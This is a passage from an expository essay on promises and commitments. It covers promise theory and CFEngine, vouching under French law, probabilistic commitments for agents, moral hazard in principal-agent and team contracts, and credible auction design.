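In this language, the promiser is the file, but a file can't change its own owner, so cf-agent does it. *Promise Theory* calls this "somewhat fictitious" and describes the file as having promised to report its state to cf-agent and accept changes. It would be more natural to say that cf-agent promises to set the owner, since that is its own act. Making the file the promiser keeps the notation uniform, but it separates the promise from the power to keep it, which the rule against promising for others was supposed to prevent.

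The cooperation is also voluntary only in a limited sense. No outside program can force cf-agent to read the policy, but its programmers built it to do so. CFEngine's wide use is good evidence that many machines can each maintain their part of a shared policy locally. It provides little evidence about agents that have their own reasons to refuse.

### Can anyone promise another's act?

One can also argue for the rule without relying on promise theory's definitions:

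1. A promise is sound only if the promiser is able to perform it.
2. No agent can perform another agent's act.
3. Therefore no agent can soundly promise another agent's act.

The premise about ability is a standard for sound promises, not a condition for making a promise at all, because people make promises they are unable to keep. An airline that sells 100 seats to 150 passengers has promised each of them a seat. *Promise Theory* allows that someone can promise to empty the ocean with a sieve, though the promise is clearly invalid.

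It is less clear how strict the standard should be. If Ann had to be able to work on Ben's roof on Saturday whatever others did, she could not soundly promise to do it, because somebody might block the road. A more reasonable standard is that she can do it if nothing unusual happens. But a parent may also meet that standard for getting a small child to school.

The premise that no one can perform another person's act is true if taken literally. If Ann signs Ben's name, the signature is her act. She also can't guarantee that Ben himself will sign if he is able to refuse. To guarantee it, she would have to take away his alternatives, and then it is doubtful whether signing is still his choice.

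The argument works if being able to do something means being able to strictly guarantee it, and if the other agent still has a choice. It proves less if ability means only what one can normally bring about, because people can often influence each other quite reliably.

A manager tells a customer that her team will finish a report by Friday. The customer probably wants the report and doesn't care who writes it, so the manager can deliver if she is able to finish it herself or hire someone else. Otherwise she needs the team's promises. *Promise Theory* treats a manager's authority as largely made up of her subordinates' promises to accept her decisions, and points out that leaders often assume they have this support on every matter when nobody has given it. If the team has promised the work, the manager can make an assisted promise, like the bookshop's, but if she hasn't asked them, she is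 only predicting that they will do it.

A parent promises a school that his daughter will attend on Monday. If she is three, he can carry her in, so he is promising the result of his own act. If she is sixteen, he can promise to wake her, drive her to the gate and ring the school if he hears that she has left, but he can't promise that she will stay.

The rule also holds for groups, even though a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. In the earlier example of four nations, nations 1 and 2 can together guarantee that both disarm. If both sign a declaration that they will, each promises its own part and follows the rule. If nation 1 issues the declaration alone, it breaks the rule by promising nation 2's act. *Promise Theory* uses the term "superagent" for a group that makes promises as a unit, and lets the modeller draw its boundary anywhere. A radio, whose parts are wired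 together, can promise sound although none of its resistors can. The members of a committee aren't wired together, so drawing a boundary around them doesn't give the chair any power over how the others vote.

When authority is delegated, the person who speaks and the promiser are different agents. Suppose a sales representative signs a contract for her company to supply a machine. She can't supply it herself, but the promise is the company's. The company has promised in advance to accept her decisions on certain matters. If it lets her give discounts of up to 10% and she offers 40%, the company has not promised the larger discount and she has no power to grant it. *Promise Theory* recognises this as a risk of delegating, because the company has to trust her not to promise more than it would have promised itself.

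### Vouching for someone else

French law has separate rules for binding another person and for vouching for one. Under article 1203 of the Civil Code, a person acting in their own name can bind only themselves. This limit does not apply to a sales representative acting in the company's name. Article 1204 allows a person to vouch for a third party by promising that the third party will do something. If the third party does it, the voucher is free of any obligation. If not, a court may order the voucher to pay damages.

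Suppose Claire and her brother Luc own a house together. A buyer wants to sign now, but Luc is abroad, so Claire signs for herself and vouches that he will agree. If Luc approves the sale, his agreement counts from the date Claire vouched for it. If he refuses, he owes nothing, and Claire may have to pay.

Claire is therefore bound by a promise she cannot perform, so a promise can be binding without being sound. But the code gives her no power over Luc. In promise theory's notation, she has promised +payment | refusal, a conditional promise about her own act: she will pay if Luc refuses. Both descriptions require the same conduct from her, but in promise theory paying the buyer keeps her promise, while under the code it makes up for the promise's failure. A buyer who wanted the house would probably agree with the code.

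How much the buyer loses by accepting a substitute promise depends on what Claire promises. Suppose he will be €20,000 worse off if the sale falls through. If Claire promises only to do her best to persuade Luc, she can keep her word and still leave the buyer with the whole loss. If she promises to pay €5,000, he still loses €15,000. A promise of full damages covers the loss if Claire has the money, and it gives her a reason to ask Luc before she vouches for him. But damages don't help much if the buyer wanted this particular house because his mother grew up there. Similarly, a school that wants a pupil in class has little use for compensation from her parents. In these cases the hearer wanted an assurance about the third party's act, which the promiser could never give.

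### Does promising create an obligation?

Claire owes damages because vouching put her under an obligation. In promise theory, a promise is a declaration of intention that may turn out to be inaccurate, not a guarantee or an obligation (Burgess, 2026, *Quantitative Promise Theory*). Searle and many other philosophers hold that taking on an obligation is part of promising.

Bergstra and Burgess oppose "obligationism", their name for the view that promises have a unique power to create obligations and that the obligation fully accounts for the promise. They accept that promises can create obligations, but claim that one can explain most promises without appealing to obligations. They make an exception for a witness's promise to tell a court the truth, which may not make sense without the obligation it creates.

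Bergstra and Burgess's most practical argument is that an agent has the information to find and settle any conflict among its own promises, because they all come from the agent itself. Obligations can come from many sources, and a soldier with contradictory orders from two officers can't resolve the conflict without talking to both. But an agent's own promises can still be inconsistent. The agent with three switches made three promises that it could not keep together, though it could at least have discovered this without asking anyone. Bergstra and Burgess's claim that obligations can be inconsistent but promises cannot is therefore too strong. It is more defensible for promises by different agents, which can't conflict if each agent promises only what it controls.

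Some of Bergstra and Burgess's other arguments are weaker. They point out that promises can be lies, and that a person can promise that the cat has already been fed, which leaves nothing they could be obliged to do. But on Searle's account an insincere promise still binds, and the statement about the cat is an assertion, because a promise has to concern a future act. They also cite a 1983 article by Fred and Shulamit Korn about communities in which people don't promise, because such statements don't count as binding there. Bergstra and Burgess take this as evidence that a community can have promises without obligations, but one could just as well conclude that promising requires obligation.

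Their definition also has odd results. Bergstra and Burgess count a plan for a surprise party as a promise once the planner writes it in a diary, and as a mere intention again if the planner tears out the page before telling anyone. If Ann writes in her diary that she will work on Ben's roof on Saturday, and Ben happens to read it, she has made a promise by this definition. Most people would say that Ben has found out her plan and has no complaint if she changes her mind. He would have one if she had given him her word. Bergstra and Burgess could reply that he would also lose more trust in her in that case, but they would have to explain why he should.

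The disagreement affects who can end a promise. In promise theory, the promiser can withdraw it, and the others adjust their trust. If Ann owes the work to Ben, it is up to him to release her. Promise theory's concept seems to be enough for a program like cf-agent, because an administrator mainly needs to know what the program will do. It isn't enough for Claire's buyer, who has a claim to damages whether or not he deals with her again.

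### The Downstream Principle

If a promise gives the receiver no claim on the promiser, the receiver has to protect itself against the promise being broken. Burgess draws this conclusion in his Downstream Principle, which holds that the receiver ultimately decides the outcome. If a provider fails, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame", since it could have planned for the failure and found a second provider.

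This is often good advice for receivers. Suppose a café's baker fails to deliver on one day in ten. If the café also orders from a second baker who fails as often, and the failures are independent, it will go without bread on only one day in a hundred. But if both bakers buy flour from the same mill, and the mill fails to supply them on one day in twenty, the café will go without bread at least that often. It may never find out why, because it deals only with the bakers.

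*Promise Theory* presents the principle as an observation about cause and effect, not a moral judgement, in answer to the objection that it excuses unreliable promisers. The book separates causal responsibility, which depends on an agent's freedom to get what it needs elsewhere, from culpability, which depends on good or bad intent. It also accepts that an agent may have no alternative. Burgess later blurs this distinction when he argues that blaming a chatbot for a bad answer helps no more than blaming a newspaper for bad news. People do reasonably blame a newspaper when its news is false.

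Even as a claim about causes, the principle overstates the receiver's power. Bread changes hands only where offer and acceptance overlap, so the café can refuse bread but can't guarantee that it gets any. The baker can also veto the exchange, so neither has the final say. The café has an advantage only if there are other bakers to choose from.

The principle also fits badly with the reason people want promises. If Ben cancels the roofer because Ann has promised to come, and Ann stays at home, the principle implies that he should have kept the roofer on hold. But then her promise would have saved him no work. Burgess himself explains trust as a way to avoid the work of checking on others, which is the kind of work Ben was trying to avoid.

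The principle does stop agents in the middle of a chain from passing on the blame. The bookshop receives the courier's promise, so by the same reasoning it should have had another courier ready. But an agent at the start of the chain, which depends on nobody, would escape all responsibility even if it just didn't bother to keep its promise. *Promise Theory* avoids this by also making each agent responsible for the promises it makes, but then a receiver whose provider fails can blame the provider as well as its own policy.

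## Promising a course of action instead of a result

Even when an agent promises only its own acts, chance may affect what those acts achieve. Suppose a robot has agreed to open a door for someone. It has time to flick a switch twice, and each attempt opens the door with probability 0.7. The robot controls whether it flicks the switch, but not whether the door opens. If it promises to open the door, it may break its promise through bad luck, but if it promises only to try, the person waiting doesn't know how far to rely on it.

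Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, suggest promising something in between. (This is Satinder Singh, who is not related to Munindar Singh, whose notation for social commitments appeared earlier.) The agent promises to follow a policy, which is another word for a strategy, and it states how likely the policy is to bring about what the recipient wants. It keeps the promise if

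Pr(s_T ∈ Φ | s₀, π) ≥ p

Here π is the agent's policy, s₀ is the state of the world when it makes the promise, s_T is the state at the deadline T, Φ is the set of states the recipient wants, and p is the promised probability. The promise is about how likely the policy was to reach Φ, not whether the world reached it this time. Durfee and Singh describe an agent that follows such a policy as "acting in good faith", even if the door is still shut at the deadline.

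Both attempts fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so two attempts open the door with probability 0.91. As long as the switch works 70% of the time and nobody interferes, the robot can therefore promise at least a 0.9 probability that the door opens by the second attempt, but no more than 0.7 by the first. If it always tries again after a failure, the door still stays shut in 9% of runs, but the robot has kept its promise in those runs too.

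After the first attempt fails, the chance of success drops to 0.7. If the robot had to offer a 0.9 chance from every point onwards, it would now be unable to keep its promise even though it had done nothing wrong. Durfee and Singh therefore judge the policy by its chance of success at the moment the agent made the promise. They explain in a later paper, *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments* (Durfee and Singh, 2016), that a plan built around one expected course of events can fail when something else happens. A policy already includes an action for that case, which here is to flick the switch again.

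By the same standard, an agent that succeeds by luck may still have broken its promise. Suppose the robot intends all along to give up if the first attempt fails. Its policy opens the door with probability 0.7, so it breaks a promise of 0.9 even in the runs where the door opens at once. This seems right if the promise is about what the robot does, although in those runs the person still gets through the door.

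Older logical models let an agent drop its part of a joint goal once it believes that part is unachievable or no longer worth pursuing. Durfee and Singh object that this doesn't tell the agent how to act beforehand. It could take needless risks and then declare the goal out of reach, or abandon its partners for a slightly better goal. A stated probability also helps the recipient plan. In one of their examples, an agent can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95 or within one minute with probability 0.5. The user can prepare to use the analysis if she gets the two-minute promise, but should start doing the work herself as a backup if she gets the one-minute promise.

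### The promise as a constraint on planning

An agent usually has goals of its own, and it can treat the promise as a limit on how it pursues them. Zhang and colleagues write this as a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and limits are all weighted sums. The unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), each of which is the probability that the agent will be in state s and take action a. The state includes the time, so no state can occur twice in a run. If R is the agent's own reward and P gives the probabilities of moving between states, the agent has to

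maximise Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to these conditions:

- Every x(s, a) is at least 0.
- For each state s′, the probability of acting in it, Σ x(s′, a′), equals the probability of arriving there, Σ x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a). For the starting state, the probability is 1.
- The sum of x(s, a) over all states at time T in which the door is open is at least p.

The last condition is the promise. The others ensure that the numbers describe a possible course of action.

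Suppose each attempt uses one unit of the robot's energy and the robot gains nothing from an open door. Without the promise, it would never touch the switch. Having promised 0.9, it can make the first attempt and, if that fails, try again with probability y. The door is then open with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × y, which reaches 0.9 when y is about 0.95. A robot that uses no more energy than the promise requires will therefore give up after about one in twenty failed first attempts. A promise of 0.91 would require it to try again after every failed first attempt.

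Slack is useful to an agent that learns as it goes. In Durfee and Singh's version of the example, the switch opens a gate for a human user, and a crowd may gather around it, which makes staying there worse for the robot. One of their algorithms replans after every step, but only among policies that satisfy the original promise and agree with what the robot has already done. When there was time for two attempts, the robot could have promised about 0.9, but this algorithm did best with a promise of about 0.75, which left the robot more ways to react to the crowd.

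The probability can also cover a change of mind. In another variant, the switch always works, but there is an even chance that a crowd will form, and the robot finds out on the way. Opening the gate costs the robot about 1 if the way is clear and about 5 if it is crowded. Going somewhere else costs about 0.8, and an open gate is worth 3 to the user. If the robot always opens the gate, its average cost is 3, so the two together get 3 − 3 = 0 on average. If it never does, they get −0.8. If it opens the gate only when the way is clear, they get ½ × (3 − 1) − ½ × 0.8 = 0.6 on average. The best promise is therefore a 0.5 probability of opening the gate, and if the gate stays shut, it is because the robot chose not to open it. A user who is told only "0.5" can't distinguish this robot from one with a bad switch.

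These calculations assume that the robot knows the odds. If the switch works only half the time, two attempts succeed with probability 0.75, so a robot that promised 0.9 has promised more than it can deliver. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) requires the policy to reach the promised probability p in every environment the agent considers possible. A robot that isn't sure whether its switch works with probability 0.6 or 0.7 should therefore promise at most 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 over two attempts. This protects the recipient against the robot's ignorance, much as a guarantee protects against other players, provided the true odds are among those the robot considered.

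### Opening a door and keeping it open

So far the robot has promised to bring about something that isn't yet true, which Zhang and colleagues call an achievement commitment. It could also make a maintenance commitment, such as promising to keep an open door open by not cleaning behind it until a certain time. The two are almost the same for the provider, since in each case the door has to be open at time T with probability at least p. Researchers had nevertheless found maintenance commitments harder to use. The 2023 paper attributes the difficulty to the recipient's planning, whereas researchers had assumed it was the provider's.

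The promise fixes a probability for only one moment, so the recipient has to guess what happens before then. Zhang and colleagues assume that the door changes at most once and that the recipient never prefers it shut. For an achievement promise, the recipient can then safely guess that the door will stay shut until T, because if it opens earlier, the recipient can carry on as if it were still shut and lose nothing. So if the provider keeps its word, a recipient who plans this way does at least as well on average as one who ignores the promise.

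The example has ten places in a row, numbered 0 to 9, with a gate between 0 and 1. The recipient starts at 3 and wants to reach either end in as few steps as possible. Going left takes 3 steps if the gate is open, and going right takes 6. The provider promises that the gate will be open at step 6. The recipient plans for the latest possible opening and goes right. If the gate opens at step 2, the recipient has taken 3 more steps than necessary. This is the most it can lose by planning this way, because the best route is only 3 steps shorter when the gate is always open than when it is always shut.

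Now suppose the gate is open at the start, and the provider promises only a near-zero probability of keeping it open until step 4. The matching pessimistic guess is that the gate will almost certainly shut at once, but that if it doesn't, it will stay open through step 4. The recipient therefore takes a step to the right. It sees that the gate is still open, concludes that it has time to get through, and turns back. At step 4, just as it reaches the gate, the gate shuts. The recipient then has to go all the way to the other end, and it is still walking when the example ends at step 10. Going straight left would have taken 3 steps, and ignoring the gate would have taken 6.

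The worst time for the gate to shut is just before the recipient needs it, after the recipient has taken a loss to get there. Assuming an early closure doesn't protect against this, because the recipient becomes too confident once the gate doesn't close early. The recipient can still limit its loss to 3 by ignoring the promise and going right, but then the promise is no use to it.

The example is extreme, because hardly anyone would rely on a promise with a probability near zero. At higher probabilities, the excess in the paper's examples is smaller. With a promise of 0.3, one strategy loses 14.9, where the limit for achievement would be 12. The result is also less general than the paper's abstract suggests. *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) stated that no comparable safe guess exists. The 2023 paper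 shows that five ways of guessing fail and conjectures that no safe one exists, but doesn't prove it.

They also tested the five strategies on 2,500 randomly generated pairs of provider and recipient in each of several settings, using promises the agents would have reason to choose. They measured losses as a share of the difference between a gate that is always open and one that is always shut. For achievement promises, the pessimistic guess lost at most 0.4% on average in any setting. For maintenance promises, it lost from 0.01% to 23%, and no strategy was reliably good.

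Zhang and colleagues suggest that a maintenance promise should include probabilities for some intermediate times. If the provider in the example had added that the gate would certainly be open at step 3, the recipient could have gone straight left and arrived in time. But adding these probabilities gives the provider less freedom to change its plans as it learns. The paper leaves open how many times to specify, and which ones.

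### When others see only the result

The recipient also has to decide what to think when the door stays shut. Suppose she is 90% sure that the robot tries again after a failed attempt, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it always stops after one. A robot that tries again leaves the door shut 9% of the time, and one that stops leaves it shut 30% of the time. After a single failure, the probability that the robot is keeping its promise is still

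(0.9 × 0.09) / (0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.30) ≈ 0.73

How much she learns from the failure depends on which alternative she suspects. If the alternative were a robot that never tries, the same failure would lower the figure to 0.45.

The recipient can learn more from a longer record. Over 100 independent runs, a robot that only just keeps a promise of 0.9 fails about 10 times, and it fails 20 times or more in only about one such series in 500. If she counts 20 failures, she has good reason to believe that the robot did not deliver the promised probability, but she can't tell why from the count. She would expect about 20 failures if the robot made the second attempt only half the time, and also if it always made both attempts but the switch was worn and worked with probability 0.55.

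Economists call this hidden action, and they call the incentive problem it creates moral hazard. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) considers a principal who hires an agent. The agent chooses an effort *a*, which it finds unpleasant, and effort and chance together produce a payoff *x*. The principal sees *x* but not *a*, so the agent's pay *s* can depend only on *x*. The agent is also risk-averse, meaning it prefers a steady income to an uncertain one with the same average.

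If the principal could see the effort, the agent could promise a certain level and receive a steady wage for it, with a penalty for doing less. When she can't see it, a steady wage gives the agent no reason to make any effort. Pay then has to depend on the result, so the agent bears more risk than it otherwise would. For a principal who doesn't mind risk, the best contract satisfies

1 / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

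Here U′ is the value to the agent of a little more money, f is the probability density of result x at effort a, and fₐ is the rate at which f changes as effort rises. The constant λ reflects how well the agent must do overall, and μ is positive. So the agent gets a bonus for results that more effort would make more likely and a penalty for results that more effort would make less likely.

Holmstrom illustrates this with a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. In his numerical example, if the owner could see the effort, the repairman would choose an effort of 1 for flat pay of ¼. If she sees only the running time x, the best contract pays him (¼ + ½x)², and his effort falls to ½. He gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once and about 1.56 if it runs for 2 units of time, although he may have worked equally hard in both cases.

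Holmstrom proved that, under certain assumptions, such a contract is always worse than one based on visible effort. One assumption is that every result can occur whether or not the agent shirks. If some results could only come from shirking, a heavy penalty for those results would deter shirking without affecting an honest agent. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk. Suppose a company operates the robot and each attempt costs it €7. Any payment above €10 for an open door makes every attempt worthwhile on average, because 0.7 × €10 = €7. In 9% of runs, both attempts fail and the company loses €14. A large company can average this out over many doors, but someone with a single door to open may not want to take the risk.

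When the agent does mind risk, further evidence about its effort helps. Holmstrom showed that even a noisy signal is valuable if it adds information about effort to what the result already gives and costs nothing to obtain and use. Suppose the machine in the repair example can also break down because of a part outside the repairman's control. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when that part was the cause. Where information is costly, she can investigate only after bad results, or at random. If a check reveals effort exactly and the penalty can be large enough, even very rare checks are enough to motivate the agent. Holmstrom's theorem does not give the size of the benefit, so a weak signal may not be worth its price.

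An agent that promises "best effort" is promising only its own conduct, which it can control. But if the recipient sees only the result, a self-interested agent has little reason to keep the promise. The recipient also can't tell from any number of shut doors that the promise was broken, whereas a long enough record could contradict "0.9 by the second attempt". A promise of best effort is worth more if the recipient can see some of the work, or if the promiser shares the loss from a bad result. Payment for results still isn't a complete answer, because a company paid only for open doors has little reason to keep the corridor clear. In his 2016 prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom describes how he moved from models focused narrowly on such payment to ones in which employees have several tasks and firms also use non-financial incentives.

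### Hidden effort in teams

When several agents produce one result together, hidden effort causes problems even if chance plays no part in the result. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, examined partners who each choose an effort and share what they produce. Only total output x is visible, so each partner's share sᵢ(x) can depend only on x, and the shares must add up to x (Border, *Moral hazard in teams*). Holmstrom showed that no such division gets all the partners to choose the efforts best for the team.

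Suppose output is the sum of two partners' efforts, and an effort of a costs the partner who makes it a²/2. Together they do best if each chooses 1, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 after costs. If they split the output equally, each gets only half of any extra unit she produces, so each chooses ½, and together they are left with 0.75. Ten equal partners would each choose 1/10 and together be left with 0.95 instead of 5. A different split won't solve this, because a partner will choose 1 only if she receives all of any extra unit she produces, and two partners can't both receive all of the same unit.

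The partners could instead agree that each gets 1 if output reaches 2, and nobody gets anything if it falls short. Then each does best to choose 1 if the other does. But somebody outside the team has to take whatever a failed team produces, because the partners would rather divide it among themselves. Holmstrom gives this role to a principal, and concludes that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. Both partners doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if one does nothing, the other would have to spend 2 to earn 1. As in the stag hunt, each needs a reason to believe the other will do her part.

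When chance also affects output, the same penalty can fall on a team whose members all kept their word. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work when the agents are risk-averse. He describes a "massacre" contract that punishes every member but one when output is low. The spared member can receive what the others lose, so no outsider is needed. This contract achieves the best efforts in a wider range of cases than any other that keeps all the output in the team, but it may punish a hardworking member for a colleague's failure.

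Shirking is also harder to detect in larger teams. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) treats the problem as one of statistical testing and finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts when the principal sees only their joint output. For example, a single robot that stops making second attempts fails about 30 times in 100 runs instead of 9, an increase of about seven standard deviations. If it is one of ten robots with 100 runs each, and the recipient sees only the total, the expected number of failures rises from 90 to 111, an increase of only about 2.3 standard deviations. Even if she notices the increase, she can't tell which robot is responsible.

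If she can see each door separately, the other robots' results may help explain a failure. When every door on the same power supply stays shut on the same day, a power fault is a more likely cause than all ten robots neglecting their work. Holmstrom's 1982 paper applies his idea of an informative signal to such comparisons between agents. *Contracts for Teams Under Imperfect Observability* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024) extends Holmstrom's single-agent result to teams whose output affects the outcome only with some probability. In the paper's best contracts, a member's incentive pay depends on their own productivity and on how much their work complements that of other productive members.

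Teams can sometimes do without an outsider if they have more than one measure of output. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, finds that a team of n members can, in nearly all cases, secure efficient efforts by dividing the output if the number of separate measures exceeds the total number of effort choices divided by n − 1. If each member has one effort choice, a single measure is never enough, a team of two needs three measures, and a larger team needs only two.

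## Vague promises and promises that can be checked

Ann and Ben also share a well, which is low after a dry spring. Ann tells Ben, "I will cooperate." Ben can't tell from this how much water she will leave him. By September they could disagree about whether she kept her word without either of them lying. Ann has to add several things to make her promise one that Ben can plan around and check.

1. The act: "I will pump less water." This is Ann's own act, whereas "the well will last all summer" would also depend on Ben and the rain. But if she pumps one cup less than last year, she has kept her word.
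2. The quantity: "I will pump at most 500 litres a day."
3. The condition: "I will do this on any day that starts with the water below the red mark." They can both see the mark. If the condition were "unless my vegetables need more", only Ann would know when it applied.
4. The deadline: "This runs from 1 July to 31 August." Otherwise Ann might think that the promise ended with the first storm, and Ben that it never ends.
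5. The evidence: "My pump has a meter, and you can read it every evening." One reading in September would not be enough, because the limit applies to each day.
6. The judge: "If we disagree, the plumber decides." They may need her if the meter sticks, or if Ann pumps 900 litres one day to put out a fire in her shed.
7. The consequence: "I will pay you €5 for every 100 litres above the limit."

The payment makes the promise a commitment because Ann now loses money if she breaks it. But the payment may be too small to stop her. If another 100 litres would save €8 worth of lettuces, she gains by pumping the water and paying the €5. She and Ben should also agree whether the €5 is a penalty for breaking the promise or a price at which she may buy more water. If it is a penalty, she still wrongs Ben by breaking the promise, even if she pays.

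A favour between neighbours rarely needs all seven items on the list. When Ann promises to work on Ben's roof on Saturday, he will see whether she comes, and neither of them would want a plumber to judge whether she kept her promise. Even the full list can leave gaps. The meter records only what Ann pumps, so she could draw another 200 litres with a bucket without breaking her promise.

### Control, precision and verifiability

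People who ask for a "concrete" promise may want any of three things: that the promiser can keep it by its own acts, that its wording settles which acts would keep or break it, or that somebody can find out afterwards whether the promiser kept it. A promise can have any one of these properties without the other two.

| Promise | Within the promiser's control | Precise | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
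| Ann to Ben: "I will keep your interests in mind." | yes | no | no |
| Claire to the buyer: "Luc will think about your offer for ten minutes tonight." | no | yes | no |
| Ann to Ben: "My brother will bake you a nice cake, and your mother will decide whether it is nice." | no | no | yes |

The cake is the odd case because the promise is vague but can still be checked. The word "nice" leaves open which cakes would do, but anybody can find out what Ben's mother says. Contracts that require work "to the client's satisfaction" are similar. The person judging decides what is good enough only after the work is done, so the promiser runs the risk that this person has unusual tastes.

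Ann's promise about the pump has all three properties as long as the meter works. If the meter breaks, the promise is still precise and within her control, and she could check it by counting buckets into a tank, but Ben could not. So to call a promise verifiable, one has to say who would verify it. Ben may see Ann's sprinkler running all night and still have nothing that would convince the plumber. Rasmusen makes this distinction for contracts. One party may be unable to observe something important, or it may be too costly to prove in court. Economists usually reserve "unverifiable" for the second problem.

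### What a single bidder can check

An auctioneer who promises to follow the rules of her own auction is making a promise only about her own actions, and the rules can be exact. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) asked whether she would follow them if she could get away with breaking them.

In their model, she deals with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. A bidder knows what the two of them said to each other, whether he won and what he paid. He doesn't hear the other calls. The auctioneer may break the rules in any way that leaves each bidder with an "innocent explanation", which means that some set of bids by the others would have given him exactly the same experience if she had followed the rules. Let oᵢ(S, θ) be what bidder i observes when the auctioneer acts according to S and the bidders value the object at θ. If S* stands for following the rules, then S is a safe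 deviation if, for every bidder i and every θ, there are valuations θ̂₋ᵢ for the others such that

oᵢ(S, θ) = oᵢ(S*, (θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ))

An auction is credible if the auctioneer expects to do at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three people bid €100, €70 and €40 by telephone. The winner should pay €70, but the auctioneer charges him €99 and tells him that this was the second-highest bid. She makes an extra €29. The winner can't rule out that someone bid €99, and the losers know only that somebody outbid them. If she charged him €101, he would know that she had cheated, because the rules never make him pay more than he bid. So he can verify that he paid no more than his own bid, but not that the price was the second-highest bid.

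Publishing the price doesn't solve this. The bidder who offered €70 sees a price of €99 and assumes the third bidder offered it, and the third bidder assumes the same about him. Even if the winner rings one of them, the other could still have bid €99. Someone would have to learn both losing bids to detect the lie. If there were only two bidders and both knew it, the loser could spot it from the published price.

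Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. The customer trusted him and had sent in high bids by mail. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him, was furious when she found out. Akbarpour and Li also cite a trade newsletter's report that companies running online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. The advertisers and the websites selling the space would have had to pool their data to find out who was cheating them.

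Bidders who suspect this may stay away. If they do bid, they have to guess what both the seller and the other bidders will do. According to *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), the problem is likely to be worse when bids are sealed, when bidders take part by mail, telephone or internet, and when the seller has less of a reputation to lose.

One solution is to have the winner pay his own bid. He knows what he bid, so the auctioneer can't charge him more without his noticing, and she can't do better than sell to the highest bidder. Akbarpour and Li prove that this first-price auction, with a suitable minimum price, is essentially the only credible one among sealed-bid auctions that maximise expected revenue and charge only the winner. The proof assumes that the bidders' valuations are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution. But first-price auctions are harder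 for bidders. Someone who values the object at €100 and bids €100 gains nothing by winning, so he has to guess how far below €100 he can bid and still win. In an honest second-price auction, he can do no better than bid €100, whatever the others bid.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and he pays the price at which the last rival quit. The auctioneer can cheat here too, by pretending that a rival is still bidding, but it doesn't pay. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €100, and the last rival quits at €70. The auctioneer can sell now for €70 or let the price run on to €80. The remaining bidder's valuation is between €70 and €100, so he will stay to €80 with probability ⅔, and she can expect ⅔ × €80, or about €53. More generally, raising the price from p by a small amount e gains her about e if he stays, but with probability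 e/(100 − p) he quits and she loses p. This is worth doing only if p is below €50. An auctioneer who wants the most revenue will already have set her minimum price at €50, so she has no reason to invent bids above it.

The bidder still can't see what happens on the other telephones, but he can rely on the auctioneer because he can refuse the price she might lie about. Akbarpour and Li sum up their results as a trilemma. A revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can have at most two of these three properties: it is sealed-bid, honest bidding is every bidder's best strategy, and it is credible.

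The results depend on what the bidders know about the seller. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show that the best first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller knows her own costs and the bidders don't. For example, she could take one bid and then quote the next bidder a higher minimum price, which he would attribute to high costs. The ascending auction is still credible in their model.

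Public announcements help, but only with what the seller announces. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* notes that bidders may be unable to verify that she didn't approach one of them with a private deal beforehand. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) gives bidders a channel on which any of them can send a message to everyone. Cryptography can add the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which fixes a bid but hides it until the bidder opens it. The auctioneer then can't invent a bid of €99 after seeing one of €100, although she may still slip in fake envelopes at the start. An earlier design that used such envelopes but sent all messages through the auctioneer is credible only if extremely high valuations are rare enough.

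### Promises that each hearer can check alone

Li had already asked in 2017 what an organiser could achieve if she could make only promises of this limited kind. She can commit to each participant separately, and only to acts that the participant will observe. She can tell a bidder in an ascending auction, "The price will go up in steps. If you quit, you pay nothing, and if you win, you pay the price at which the bidding stopped." He can check all of that from his own telephone. She cannot commit to "You will pay the second-highest bid", because that is a promise about messages that other people sent.

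Li found that the rules she can carry out with such promises are exactly those that an "obviously strategy-proof" mechanism can carry out. In such a mechanism, as Golowich and Li (2021) explain, the best possible result of departing from the truth is no better than the worst possible result of telling it, from the point where the two choices first differ. Suppose a bidder values the object at €100 and the price in an ascending auction stands at €60. If he quits, he gets 0. If he stays until €100, the worst he can get is also 0, so he doesn't have to think about the other bidders. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding €100 could get him nothing, while bidding €90 could win him the object for €10. Bidding €100 is still never worse, but to see this he has to compare the two bids for each thing the others might do.

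The two ideas are connected because a bidder who can rely only on what he sees has to allow for any result the promise doesn't rule out. He has to treat the auctioneer's hidden acts much like an unhelpful opponent's. If honesty is his best course even then, it doesn't matter what she does out of his sight. Li's result doesn't cover whether the auctioneer will want to keep her promises, which Akbarpour and Li studied later.

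### Reasons to leave a promise vague

Ann's bucket shows the risk Ben would take by making every promise as precise as possible. When a promise covers only the parts of a job that somebody can measure, the promiser has a reason to neglect the rest. Rasmusen gives the example of a salesman whose contract sets his hours and ties his pay to his sales. His employer can't see how much time he spends helping his colleagues, so he spends none. The contract might be better if it didn't tie his pay to sales, even though sales are easy to count.

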